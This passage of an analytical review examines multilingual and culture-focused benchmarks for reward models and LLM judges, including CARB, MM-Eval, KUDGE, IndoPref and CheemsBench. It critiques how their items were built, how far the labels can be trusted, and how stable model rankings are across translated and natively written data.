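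### Do the sensitive questions change rankings?

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 language models on all the reviewed questions, in English and in translation into 41 languages. They then ranked the models separately on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions. Compared with the full set, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the agnostic questions, by a total of 3.7 places. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a total of 7.3 places. They conclude that cultural content distorts rankings on translated tests.

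The comparison may overstate this effect. The agnostic questions are 72% of the full set, so the model rankings on those two sets were bound to be similar. Even a random 28% of the questions would probably have produced more rank changes than the other 72%. The sensitive and agnostic questions also cover different subjects. More than half of the sensitive questions are from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the agnostic ones, so a model that is better at history than at physics will do relatively well on the sensitive questions whatever it knows about cultures.

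A smaller version of the test, Global-MMLU Lite, avoids the problem of unequal size by using 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in each of 15 languages. People translated or corrected all of them. Singh and colleagues report that rankings still vary more on the sensitive half, especially in low-resource languages, but in Hindi, Italian and Portuguese, models changed places more on the agnostic half. With only 200 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so models with similar scores can easily swap places by chance.

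The evidence that MMLU's cultural content is mostly Western is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this content changes rankings. The rankings that did change on the full test were mostly those of open models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored higher than the rest, almost never changed rank.

### Local facts are only part of what is missing

One remedy is to add questions from each country, as INCLUDE does with local exams in 44 languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that such tests still measure mostly factual knowledge. They compared six versions of open models and found that INCLUDE scores closely followed scores on MMLU-Pro, an English knowledge test (Spearman correlation 0.83). When they sorted one model's INCLUDE errors by cause, over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese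 were gaps in knowledge rather than misunderstandings of the question.

Across six models, INCLUDE scores had a correlation of −0.26 with the ratings users gave the same models on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. With so few models, this correlation can't be distinguished from zero.

The results suggest that local exam questions can fill gaps in subject matter without testing how well a model uses the language. A model can correctly answer questions about traffic rules in Bengal and still write clumsy Bengali. A benchmark therefore needs both items about local matters and items where one answer is better because it is better written.

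### How CARB was built

Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB) to test what M-RewardBench leaves out. CARB has 8,576 items, each with one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Items | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Cultural Atlas, an Australian website about the world's cultures (880), and MANGO, a collection of statements about cultures (1,200) |
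| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their opinions |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms from language-learning websites and existing datasets |
| Safety | 2,000 | Four datasets for testing how models handle toxic text |

Zhang and colleagues say the benchmark covers ten cultures, which they define by language. English stands for American and British culture, Spanish for Spain and Mexico, and Arabic for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. The other seven are Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. That makes 14 countries, none in Africa, South Asia or South America. Thai is the only language of the ten not in M-RewardBench or its English original.

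GPT-4o turned statements from the two sources into commonsense questions that someone who doesn't know the culture could easily get wrong. It also translated these questions and the survey questions from English. Zhang and colleagues then dropped prompts as too easy if two weak models both picked the right answer. Three students, supervised by two experts from a translation company, corrected the rest using source documents, web searches and back-translation.

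The answers come from 24 language models. To get a right answer, Zhang and colleagues gave a strong model the prompt and a passage about the correct culture. To get the wrong ones, they gave three randomly chosen models passages on a similar topic from a different culture. For a question about China, for example, a model might get a passage about Mexico and write an answer that would suit a Mexican reader. They then used an automatic comparison to remove right answers that differed too much from the correct passage and wrong answers that were too similar to it. This procedure seems to apply mainly to the commonsense and values items, since they describe the answers in the other two domains as "natural".

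In M-RewardBench, rejected answers tend to be longer than chosen ones, a flaw carried over from its English source. This gives an advantage to an evaluator that scores short answers higher. CARB also avoids this flaw, because its chosen and rejected answers are about the same length.

### How reliable are CARB's labels?

Zhang and colleagues, who had three people check 200 items per culture, report agreement of over 80%, but their detailed results show this level only for the wrong answers.

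| Who checked | Right answers are culturally appropriate | Wrong answers are factually incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, sample | 72.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4, same sample | 78.3% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4, all items | 65.1% | 84.8% |

It isn't clear whether the human figures measure how often the annotators agreed with the labels or with each other. Either way, the right answers are less certain than the wrong ones. An item with an imperfect right answer can still be usable if the other three answers are worse.

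The annotators were students who read the source documents to learn about a culture before judging the answers, and they could use GPT-4's back-translations. Their agreement therefore mainly shows that the answers match the sources. It doesn't show that people in Jordan or Vietnam would choose the same answers.

### Results

The table shows six of the ten evaluators with the highest averages. All of them date from 2025 or earlier.

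| Evaluator | Kind | Average | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Judge | 76.5% | Arabic, 69.9% | German, 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 75.9% | Arabic, 70.4% | German, 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 74.7% | English, 66.8% | German, 84.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 73.0% | Arabic, 67.6% | German, 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 72.3% | Arabic, 67.6% | German, 80.9% |
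| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 71.0% | Vietnamese, 64.3% | English, 77.5% |

Seven of the top ten are judges. Arabic is the hardest language overall, with a best score of 70.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to how much training data each one has, but the test items also differ between languages, so the Arabic ones may be harder.

English is a good example of why these scores are difficult to compare. DeepSeek-R1 does worst in English, which is surprising for a language with so much training data. The classifiers do better in English than the judges do. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the English items in the language domain, where the right and wrong answers are very similar. One prompt asks how to decline a colleague's invitation politely. The right answer ends with "I'd love to join another time", and one of the wrong answers ends with "maybe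 I can join next time".

Zhang and colleagues argue that classifiers are better at detecting such fine differences. But it's hard to see why the second reply should count as wrong. The right answer is also the longest of the three they print, so a classifier that favors long, effusive replies would pick it even if it had learned nothing about English manners.

### Strong on safety, weak on values

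Evaluators do best on safety, where most scores are around 80%, and worst on values. The high safety scores may have little to do with culture. The prompts come from general tests of toxic language, and some of the wrong answers come from models modified to rarely refuse requests, so an evaluator with ordinary safety training could do well on these items in any country.

Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the low values scores to the subtle and subjective nature of values. Another possible reason is that a survey shows how opinions are distributed, whereas a CARB item has only one right answer. Suppose 60% of people in a country think children should above all learn obedience, and 40% put independence first. If the right answer follows the majority, an evaluator that scores a thoughtful defence of independence higher gets the item wrong. The problem is worse when one language covers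 several countries. A low values score could therefore mean that an evaluator can't identify the majority opinion, or that it doesn't treat that opinion as the only correct one.

### Do evaluators recognize the culture or only the label?

An evaluator may be able to find the right answer in CARB without knowing much about the culture, because of how the wrong answers were made. If three answers to a question about China are based on material about other countries, the evaluator may only need to notice which one sounds Chinese. The mistakes models make in practice, such as describing a custom that has died out, are often harder to spot. The top score of 76.5% shows that the items aren't trivial, but errors in the labels could also keep scores down.

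Zhang and colleagues tested how much evaluators rely on such surface cues. They changed the right answers to 300 Arabic, Chinese and Spanish commonsense items in four ways. One answer begins, in translation, "The Chinese value collectivism and emphasize harmony and unity within groups".

| Change | Example | Should the score change much? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the central idea | Collectivism becomes individualism | Yes |
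| Remove the name of the culture | "The Chinese" becomes "people" | No |
| Translate the answer | The Chinese answer becomes Spanish | No |
| Rephrase it | Same meaning in different words | No |

The last column gives Zhang and colleagues' view. Only three of the ten evaluators matched that view: Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The scores of the other seven depended more on superficial features than on the central idea.

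The result is worrying, but the test is a little too strict. Someone who asks a question in Chinese usually wants an answer in Chinese, so an evaluator has good reason to mark down a Spanish one. Zhang and colleagues concede that a language mismatch lowers scores, but they think a robust evaluator should minimize the effect. For the judges, they also measured the probability each model assigned to the answer instead of its verdict. The two are related but far from identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69 on commonsense items.

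The example also shows a weakness in the benchmark. The prompt asks which beliefs about China are true, and the answer it counts as right is a sweeping generalization about more than a billion people that many Chinese readers might object to.

### What CARB adds to M-RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues tested some evaluators on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of both benchmarks.

| Evaluator | Kind | M-RewardBench | CARB |
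|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Judge | 92.3% | 76.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 90.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Judge | 86.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 80.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Judge | 79.9% | 59.9% |
| RRM-7B | Judge | 79.9% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o and RRM-7B are almost level on M-RewardBench but 31 points apart on CARB. CARB's format exaggerates the gap, because picking the best of four answers is harder than picking the better of two. If an evaluator's chances of preferring the right answer to each wrong one were independent, RRM-7B's 40.9% would correspond to about 74% on pairs, and GPT-4o's 72.3% to about 90%. They would still be about 16 points apart, a large difference that M-RewardBench doesn't show.

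Zhang and colleagues note that judges like RRM-7B were trained mostly on mathematics and code. M-RewardBench contains so much of both that a judge can score fairly well on it with little knowledge of the countries where people speak the language being tested. CARB exposes this weakness better, and its scores also predicted performance on cultural tasks much better than M-RewardBench's did.

A high CARB score doesn't prove cultural knowledge. Zhang and colleagues retrained a small judge, RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, on their own preference data. Its CARB score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, almost level with Qwen3-235B-A22B, while its M-RewardBench score rose by only 1.4 points. Around 45% of the training items were by-products of building CARB. The judge may have learned a lot about the three cultures, but it may also have learned to recognize CARB's wrong answers. The training data also included almost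 12,000 items based on ratings by native speakers, so some of the improvement could well reflect cultural knowledge. Testing the judge on wrong answers from a different source would help show how much.

CARB also depends on English more than its subject suggests. GPT-4o translated slightly more than half of the prompts in the nine other languages from English. The commonsense questions are often ones a visitor would ask. GPT-4o's instructions for writing them included the example "What should someone do before entering a Japanese home?" Few people in Japan need to ask a language model that. Someone there is more likely to want help with a Japanese tax form or a polite email to a landlord, which an English guide to Japanese culture is unlikely to cover.

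## How do benchmarks designed for many languages differ?

MM-Eval relies less on English than CARB does, though more than its description suggests. Son and colleagues built it because they think translating a whole preference dataset can invalidate labels and leaves out problems specific to other languages, such as an answer that switches to English halfway through. They first released it in 2024, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

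The core of MM-Eval has 4,981 two-answer items in 18 languages. A separate part uses the same content in 122 languages to test whether evaluators score consistently.

Son and colleagues set themselves three rules. They would not machine-translate entire preference datasets. They would check every prompt with its two answers to make sure one answer was clearly but not trivially better, and drop any subset that failed. Wherever possible, the chosen answer would be verifiably correct or one that people had already preferred.

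### How much of MM-Eval is native?

These rules limit translation but don't exclude it, and three of the five core subsets start from English prompts.

| Subset | Items | Languages | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | Translated mathematics problem from MGSM | Correct solution by Qwen2.5-72B | Wrong solution by the same model |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | Written by a person | Reply that people ranked higher | Reply that people ranked lower |
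| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | Word task in the target language | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| Language Hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | English prompt, translated by GPT-4o and corrected by native speakers | GPT-4o's answer, edited by native speakers | The same answer with foreign words inserted |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | English prompt, translated by Google Translate | Refusal by GPT-4o-mini | Unsafe answer, translated by Google Translate |

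In MM-Eval, only Chat and Linguistics are natively written. Chat comes from OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of dialogues that people wrote and ranked. Linguistics tests rhymes, alphabetical order and homophones (words that sound alike). In one English item, the rejected answer gives "ears" and "nose" as homophones. M-RewardBench had to drop its rhyme item, but MM-Eval has separate rhymes for each language, based on word lists that native speakers checked.

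These two subsets contain 722 of the 4,602 non-English items, or about 16%, and they are mostly in European languages. Chinese is the only non-European language with any natively written items, and it has 41. Arabic, Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Vietnamese have none.

The other subsets still differ from M-RewardBench in a useful way, because most of their answers are not translations. In Reasoning, one model wrote both solutions in the language of the question, so they should have a similar style and layout. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that the two solutions in RewardBench's mathematics items have different layouts. The chosen solution puts the final number in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so an evaluator could pass these items by recognizing the layout. Machine translation would probably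 leave the layout intact, so M-RewardBench may well have the same flaw in 23 languages.

The two answers in each Language Hallucination item are also similar in style. GPT-4o made each rejected answer by inserting foreign words into the chosen one. In a Basque item about parks, for example, the rejected answer contains "urban green spaces" and "mental health" in English. The authors then checked that the inserted words looked like a mistake a language model would make.

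### Scores in the 2024 tests

Son and colleagues tested 12 evaluators, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows seven of them.

| Evaluator | Kind | Reasoning | Chat | Linguistics | Language Hallucination | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Classifier | 74.6% | 63.5% | 77.5% | 83.7% | 81.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5% | 72.4% | 91.7% | 82.6% | 42.6% | 74.6% |
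| GPT-4o | Judge | 82.9% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 69.2% | 37.6% | 69.9% |
| Self-Taught-Evaluator-Llama3.1-70B | Judge | 71.7% | 63.1% | 60.4% | 97.6% | 53.9% | 69.3% |
| Prometheus2-8x7B | Judge | 68.6% | 74.8% | 64.7% | 72.7% | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Classifier | 78.3% | 73.7% | 79.1% | 87.8% | 14.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judge | 58.1% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 7.8% | 51.0% |

The best overall score in 2024 was 76.2%, but newer models do better. Anugraha and colleagues measured 82.0% for Qwen3-8B and 80.1% for the smaller Qwen3-4B, neither of which was specially trained as a judge.

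The total is the unweighted average of the five subsets, so Safety counts as much as Reasoning, which has twice as many items. Because Safety scores vary so much, they largely determine the ranking. Without Safety, GPT-4 Turbo leads with 82.6%, FsfairX rises from seventh to second, and Skywork drops from first to fifth with 74.8%. The subset scores are therefore more useful than the total for choosing an evaluator.

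No evaluator reached 75% on Chat, the subset closest to ordinary use. Its labels come from human rankings, and disagreement between people limits scores even in English. Wang and colleagues also criticize OpenAssistant for relying on volunteers with limited quality control. The low Chat scores are therefore weak evidence that evaluators have trouble with languages other than English.

Son and colleagues report that average accuracy on Linguistics is 12.8% lower in low-resource languages than in English. But Galician is the only low-resource language in this subset, and it has just 75 items. Three of the four GPT judges scored 13 to 19 points lower on German, a high-resource language, than on Galician, so the amount of training data isn't the only factor affecting accuracy here.

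### Why Reasoning gets easier in Telugu

In Reasoning, many evaluators do best in languages with little training data.

| Language | Items | GPT-4o | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 115 | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| French | 144 | 82.6% | 74.3% |
| Swahili | 215 | 82.3% | 77.7% |
| Bengali | 220 | 85.0% | 76.4% |
| Telugu | 222 | 89.6% | 81.1% |

Son and colleagues attribute this to how they made the wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers randomly picked one that reached the right answer and one that didn't. Qwen's wrong solutions are often persuasive in English but more likely to be obviously wrong in Telugu, so an evaluator needs less skill to reject the Telugu ones.

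Differences in problem difficulty may be another reason. MGSM has 250 problems in each language, but a problem is usable only if Qwen got it right at least once and wrong at least once. More than half dropped out in English, presumably because Qwen solved most of them all 32 times, but only 28 dropped out in Telugu. The remaining English problems are therefore probably the harder ones, while the Telugu set still includes many easy problems.

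Both explanations mean that Reasoning scores can't be compared between languages, even though the problems come from a parallel dataset. Writing the answers separately in each language avoids translation errors, but it makes an item's difficulty depend on how good the answering model is in that language.

MM-Eval also took its math problems from the original MGSM. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* later corrected MGSM's translations, so some of MM-Eval's labels may be wrong.

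### Why evaluators fail Safety

Eight of the 12 evaluators scored below 50% on Safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.8%, so it preferred the unsafe answer in more than nine out of ten items.

Bad translation can't easily explain this, because it should have helped evaluators pick the refusals over the unsafe answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in the target language, while the unsafe answers went through Google Translate. Son and colleagues found that the refusals were more fluent, so an evaluator could have passed many items by judging style alone.

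Evaluators also do badly in English, where neither answer is a translation. GPT-4o scored 41.3% on the English items and GPT-3.5 Turbo 6.5%, so the main problem is not multilingual. Son and colleagues suspect that the cause is the prompts, which come from WildGuard, a test that includes disguised harmful requests. One prompt asks for a story about a teacher who can turn into a student, a premise that leads to inappropriate relationships at a school. A judge that treats this as an ordinary writing task will prefer the answer that contains a story.

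Still, the difference in fluency makes some of the results hard to interpret. Tülu 2.5 13B RM, a classifier, scored 15.2% in English and 80.2% in Thai. The model probably gave the unsafe answer a lower score in Thai because the translation was clumsy or because the model couldn't process the Thai text well. It's unlikely to be much better at recognizing harmful requests in Thai. The labels are still correct, as Son and colleagues argue, since the refusal is both safer and better written.

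Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, because an evaluator gets them despite the extra help. Skywork's score fell from 91.3% in English to 65.6% in Swahili and 64.5% in Basque, which looks like a real weakness in those languages.

### Who writes the prompts in native preference sets?

Several other datasets contain no translated answers, and most of these contain no translated prompts either. Language models write the answers in nearly all of them, so "native" usually describes the prompts and the people who judge the answers.

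Some builders write the prompts themselves. Son, who led the work on MM-Eval, also led the work on KUDGE, a Korean test described in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024). The team wrote 90 instructions covering nine areas of Korean knowledge, with a model answer and a grading guide for each. For Indonesian, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *IndoPref*, collected 522 prompts in ten categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Native speakers wrote many of these from scratch and adapted others from teaching materials, websites and articles. Wiyono and colleagues call the dataset "fully human-authored", but five language models generated the answers.

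Prompts from real users are a better guide to what people ask than prompts from existing datasets. In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used both for CheemsBench, a Chinese benchmark with 1,146 prompts from existing datasets and 1,346 instructions from users. Of the 17 leading evaluators they list, all but GPT-4o were less accurate on the user instructions. Wen and colleagues suggest that these instructions resemble the evaluators' training data less. If so, a test drawn only from published datasets will make evaluators look slightly better than they are, even if none of it is translated.

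The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference takes its prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The conversations date from before April 2023, when models were much weaker outside English. Wang and colleagues think users may have kept their requests simple for this reason.

The largest native collection is French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors enter any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By February 2026 the site had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. Fewer than 6% of queries use the site's suggested prompts. Schools and universities use the site widely, which probably explains why science and education account for almost a third of the topics.

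*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) falls between writing prompts in each language and translating them from English. It started with English templates that contain gaps for a country, a nationality or a holiday, which native speakers from each region translated and filled in. One template asks how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a given country. The answers have to suit the region, but the same English-language writers decided what to ask in all 47 language varieties, a weakness MENLO shares with CARB's translated questions.

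Community Alignment also mixes methods. Participants wrote some of the prompts, and others were prepared in advance. The dataset covers English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. *PLURAL* (2026), a study of how values differ between countries, used only the prompts that participants wrote, because participants had been asked to discuss something that mattered to them. That still left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil.

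### How much do the labellers agree?

| Dataset | Language | Who labelled it | Size | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUDGE | Korean | 15 annotators, two per answer | 2,506 rated answers and 818 pairs | 84% of ratings within one point of each other |
| IndoPref | Indonesian | Two groups of native speakers | 4,099 pairs | Alpha of 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency |
| CheemsBench | Chinese | 29 professional annotators | 17,600 pairs | 20 to 22% of judgments in conflict |
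| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 13 languages | Three to five fluent speakers per pair | 8,063 pairs | Weighted kappa of 0.86 |
| MENLO | 47 varieties | At least three native speakers per pair | 6,423 pairs | Alpha of 0.84 |
| compar:IA | Mostly French | The visitor who wrote the prompt | Over 250,000 votes | None |

The agreement figures aren't comparable with one another, and several are less impressive than they look. KUDGE's annotators rated answers from 1 to 5. Two people choosing ratings at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so agreement of 84% is good but not close to perfect. Son, Ko and colleagues left out answers with larger disagreements, then paired answers rated above 3 with answers rated 2 or lower. This makes the labels fairly reliable but the pairs easy to judge. The best evaluator in 2024 was already right on 90% of them.

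IndoPref and MENLO use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Both calculate it from ratings of single answers. But a preference item only records which answer is better, and two people can disagree about which is better even when their ratings are very similar. This may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best evaluator on IndoPref, reached only 74.3% despite an alpha of 0.97. Wiyono and colleagues also acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow section of the population. People with similar backgrounds will agree more often.

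In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations per pair that agreed most and dropped the pair if even these were far apart, so some of the agreement between annotators comes from this selection. Their agreement statistic also gives very little weight to small differences. If one annotator slightly prefers the first answer and another slightly prefers the second, this counts for at most a ninth of the largest possible disagreement, even though they chose opposite answers. This matters for the multilingual part, where slight preferences were common.

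For CheemsBench, annotators compared three answers at a time, and their judgments sometimes formed a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Wen and colleagues treated the answers in such a circle as equally good, which produced a consistent ranking. About a fifth of the original judgments conflicted with that ranking, even though the annotators were professionals with detailed guidelines. GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with it more often, at 26% for prompts from existing datasets and 32% for user instructions.

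Visitors to compar:IA judge answers to their own prompts, so nobody checks their votes. They know best what they wanted, but they often can't tell which answer to a factual question is right. They may also vote for a neat layout or a longer text. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines these influences in 137,293 decisive French votes. Termignon and colleagues treat their ranking of models as indicative only. Turning such votes into gold labels would require someone else to judge at least a sample.

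Disagreement among annotators is sometimes worth keeping, because it can show where a population is divided. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so readers can see divisions that would be lost with a single gold label.

### What judges miss in native answers

KUDGE includes a small experiment on errors that a Korean reader should notice. An annotator inserted false information into good answers, and three reviewers confirmed the error in 54 of them. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these answers one at a time, each detected the error in only nine. GPT-4o detected one of the 34 errors that changed only a word or so, and Claude detected none.

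The two judges did better when they saw the false answer next to the original, and picked the original in 67% and 69% of the pairs. Two classifiers did worse than guessing, with 39% and 43%, although with 54 pairs this could be due to chance. The experiment had no English version, and the judges might miss small factual errors in English too, so the results can't all be attributed to Korean. But they do show that a high score on ordinary KUDGE pairs doesn't mean an evaluator checks facts.

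IndoPref's hardest category is translation. Half of the 12 evaluators scored below 50% on it and the best reached 60.9%, whereas most scored around 80% on creative writing. M-RewardBench couldn't have shown this, because its translation items cover only German and Chinese. Wiyono and colleagues also tested the judges with instructions in Indonesian instead of English. GPT-4.1's score fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by less than half a point.

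MENLO's judges graded both answers, and Whitehouse and colleagues derived a win, a loss or a tie from the grades. GPT-4.1 matched the human result in 59.2% of cases, the best score among the untrained judges. This is lower than typical scores on M-RewardBench, but ties make the task harder, since a random guess among three outcomes is right only a third of the time.

### The price of native items

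Native items need a lot of human work. A CheemsBench annotator completes about 40 three-way comparisons a day. With five comparisons for each of 2,492 prompts, one person would need more than 300 working days to label everything once, and the procedure requires two independent annotators and several rounds of review. KUDGE took much less work because it is small. Rating 31 answers to each of 90 instructions twice, at about two and a half minutes per rating, takes around 230 hours.

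Native sets tend to be small, at least per language, because they take so much effort to build. M-RewardBench, which is translated, has 2,869 items in each language, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. MM-Eval has 277 items per language on average. For its 75 Linguistics items in one language, the margin at the same score is about 9 points. MENLO's test set has about 38 pairs per variety, so a score of 60% in a single variety has a margin of about 16 points.

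Even the larger pair counts can overstate how much independent evidence a benchmark provides, because many pairs share a prompt and often an answer. IndoPref's 4,099 pairs come from 522 prompts, and KUDGE's 818 pairs come from at most 90. An evaluator that misunderstands one of KUDGE's Korean instructions may fail nine pairs at once.

Coverage is uneven too. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, while Indonesian makes up 2%, or about 170 pairs. This is because the dataset's mix of languages follows that of the people who shared their ChatGPT conversations. In MM-Eval, no language has all five subsets. Telugu has only Reasoning, Chinese has Reasoning and Chat, and Arabic has Language Hallucination and Safety. Average scores for Arabic and Chinese would therefore come from entirely different tests.

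When native benchmarks don't share items, their scores are weak evidence of which language an evaluator handles better, even if the benchmarks are good. GPT-4o scored 87.8% on KUDGE's Korean pairs. On CheemsBench, which is in Chinese, it scored 64.0% on prompts from existing datasets and 72.7% on user instructions. Yet Korean was GPT-4o's worst language on M-RewardBench, where all languages have the same items. The most likely explanation for the higher score on KUDGE is that it only pairs good answers with bad ones, while CheemsBench also includes pairs in which one answer is just slightly better.

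## Do model rankings change on natively written data?

Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, but rankings are more robust. If a native Indonesian test is harder than a translated one by the same amount for every evaluator, the best evaluator should still come first. A developer who only needs to choose between evaluators could then rely on the translated test, even if its scores are too high or too low.

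Rankings mostly hold when a different system translates the items, but comparing two translations doesn't show whether the same evaluators would lead on natively written items.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would score the same evaluators on two sets of items in one language, say Indonesian. One set would be translated from English and the other written by Indonesian speakers. Both would have the same mix of tasks, source of answers and kind of labels.

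Even then, the translated and native sets would differ in both wording and subject matter. A third set, in which Indonesian speakers rewrote the English items in their own words, could separate the two. A change in ranking between the translated and rewritten sets would come from the wording, and a change between the rewritten and native sets would come from the subject matter. The test would also need a second native set to show how much rankings change by chance when only the sample of items differs.

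No study of reward models seems to have tested this. The best evidence comes from papers that score the same evaluators on several existing benchmarks, but those benchmarks differ in much more than whether their items were translated or natively written.

### Three benchmarks, 14 evaluators

Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built DIBJudge, scored 14 evaluators on the English RewardBench, M-RewardBench and MM-Eval. The table shows how seven of them rank on each benchmark.

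| Evaluator | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-4B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Across all 14 scores, the Spearman correlation is 0.96 between the English benchmark and its translated version, M-RewardBench, 0.94 between the English benchmark and MM-Eval, and 0.88 between M-RewardBench and MM-Eval. At first sight, this supports the use of translated tests, because an evaluator's rank on M-RewardBench predicts its rank on a benchmark with different items well.

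However, much of the agreement comes from four weak evaluators, which take the last four places on all three benchmarks. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.89, 0.84 and 0.66. In addition, six of the 14 evaluators are built on Qwen3 models, and four of those six were trained on the same 100,000 examples. The relative order of these six partly reflects differences in training methods within one family, and may be a poor guide to how an unrelated evaluator would perform.

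MM-Eval isn't a native counterpart to M-RewardBench either, because its tasks and languages differ and only its Chat and Linguistics subsets are natively written. A change in a model's rank between the two benchmarks, such as Nemotron-Multilingual-49B's, can therefore have several causes.

### Why Nemotron fell five places

Nemotron-Multilingual-49B ranks third on M-RewardBench but eighth on MM-Eval, largely because of one MM-Eval subset. It scored 38.29% on that subset, which is worse than guessing, and between 69% and 96% on the other four. Its average over those four would put it second. A reader who mistook MM-Eval for a native benchmark could wrongly conclude from the two rankings that this judge does well on translated text and badly on natural text.

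The published breakdown lists the low score under Reasoning, but the column headings seem to be out of order. A score of 38.29% matches 350 correct answers out of 914, the number of Safety items, but doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of the 1,970 Reasoning items. The Safety prompts and unsafe answers were both translated with Google Translate. Nemotron's score therefore fell mostly because it scored unsafe answers above refusals on translated items, so the drop isn't evidence about natively written data.

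Anugraha and colleagues give the same breakdown for more judges. If one matches the columns to the subsets by item count, Nemotron was right on 306 of the 444 Chat items and 394 of the 450 Linguistics items. Its total of 700 of the 894 natively written items is the highest among the 15 strongest judges in the breakdown, but only one more than Qwen3-14B's.

The leader on M-RewardBench, mR3-Qwen3-14B, comes 11th on these 894 native items. Across the 15 judges, the rank correlation between M-RewardBench and the native items is only 0.25. The correlation for the English RewardBench, which is not translated, is little better at 0.37, so the change in rankings isn't clear support for critics of translation. With so few judges, both figures are consistent with no correlation or a fairly strong one.

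The content of the native items also affects the rankings. Half of them are the Linguistics word puzzles, on which the two GPT-OSS models did much worse than the other judges. On the Chat half, all 15 judges scored between 65% and 71%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points, so their order on natively written conversation is nearly unknown.

The two papers aren't independent evidence, because many of their detailed scores are identical to the hundredth of a point. The detailed scores that Zhang and colleagues list for Think-as-Locals-7B are the same as those that Anugraha and colleagues list for a different model, RM-R1-14B. This is probably a mistake, but it hardly affects the comparison, since leaving out Think-as-Locals lowers the correlation between M-RewardBench and MM-Eval only from 0.88 to 0.86.

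### A comparison within Indonesian

Anugraha and colleagues also tested their judges on IndoPref, the native Indonesian benchmark. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from their scores for 23 judges. The last column leaves out the six judges that score below 80% on M-RewardBench.

| Benchmarks compared | All 23 judges | 17 strongest |
|---|---|---|
| English RewardBench and M-RewardBench | 0.89 | 0.73 |
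| English RewardBench and MM-Eval | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| M-RewardBench and MM-Eval | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| English RewardBench and IndoPref | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| M-RewardBench and IndoPref | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| MM-Eval and IndoPref | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The first row is a useful baseline because the strongest judges rank in a different order on M-RewardBench and the English RewardBench, even though the two contain the same items. The correlation of 0.51 with a completely different benchmark is lower, but it should be compared with that baseline, not with a perfect 1.

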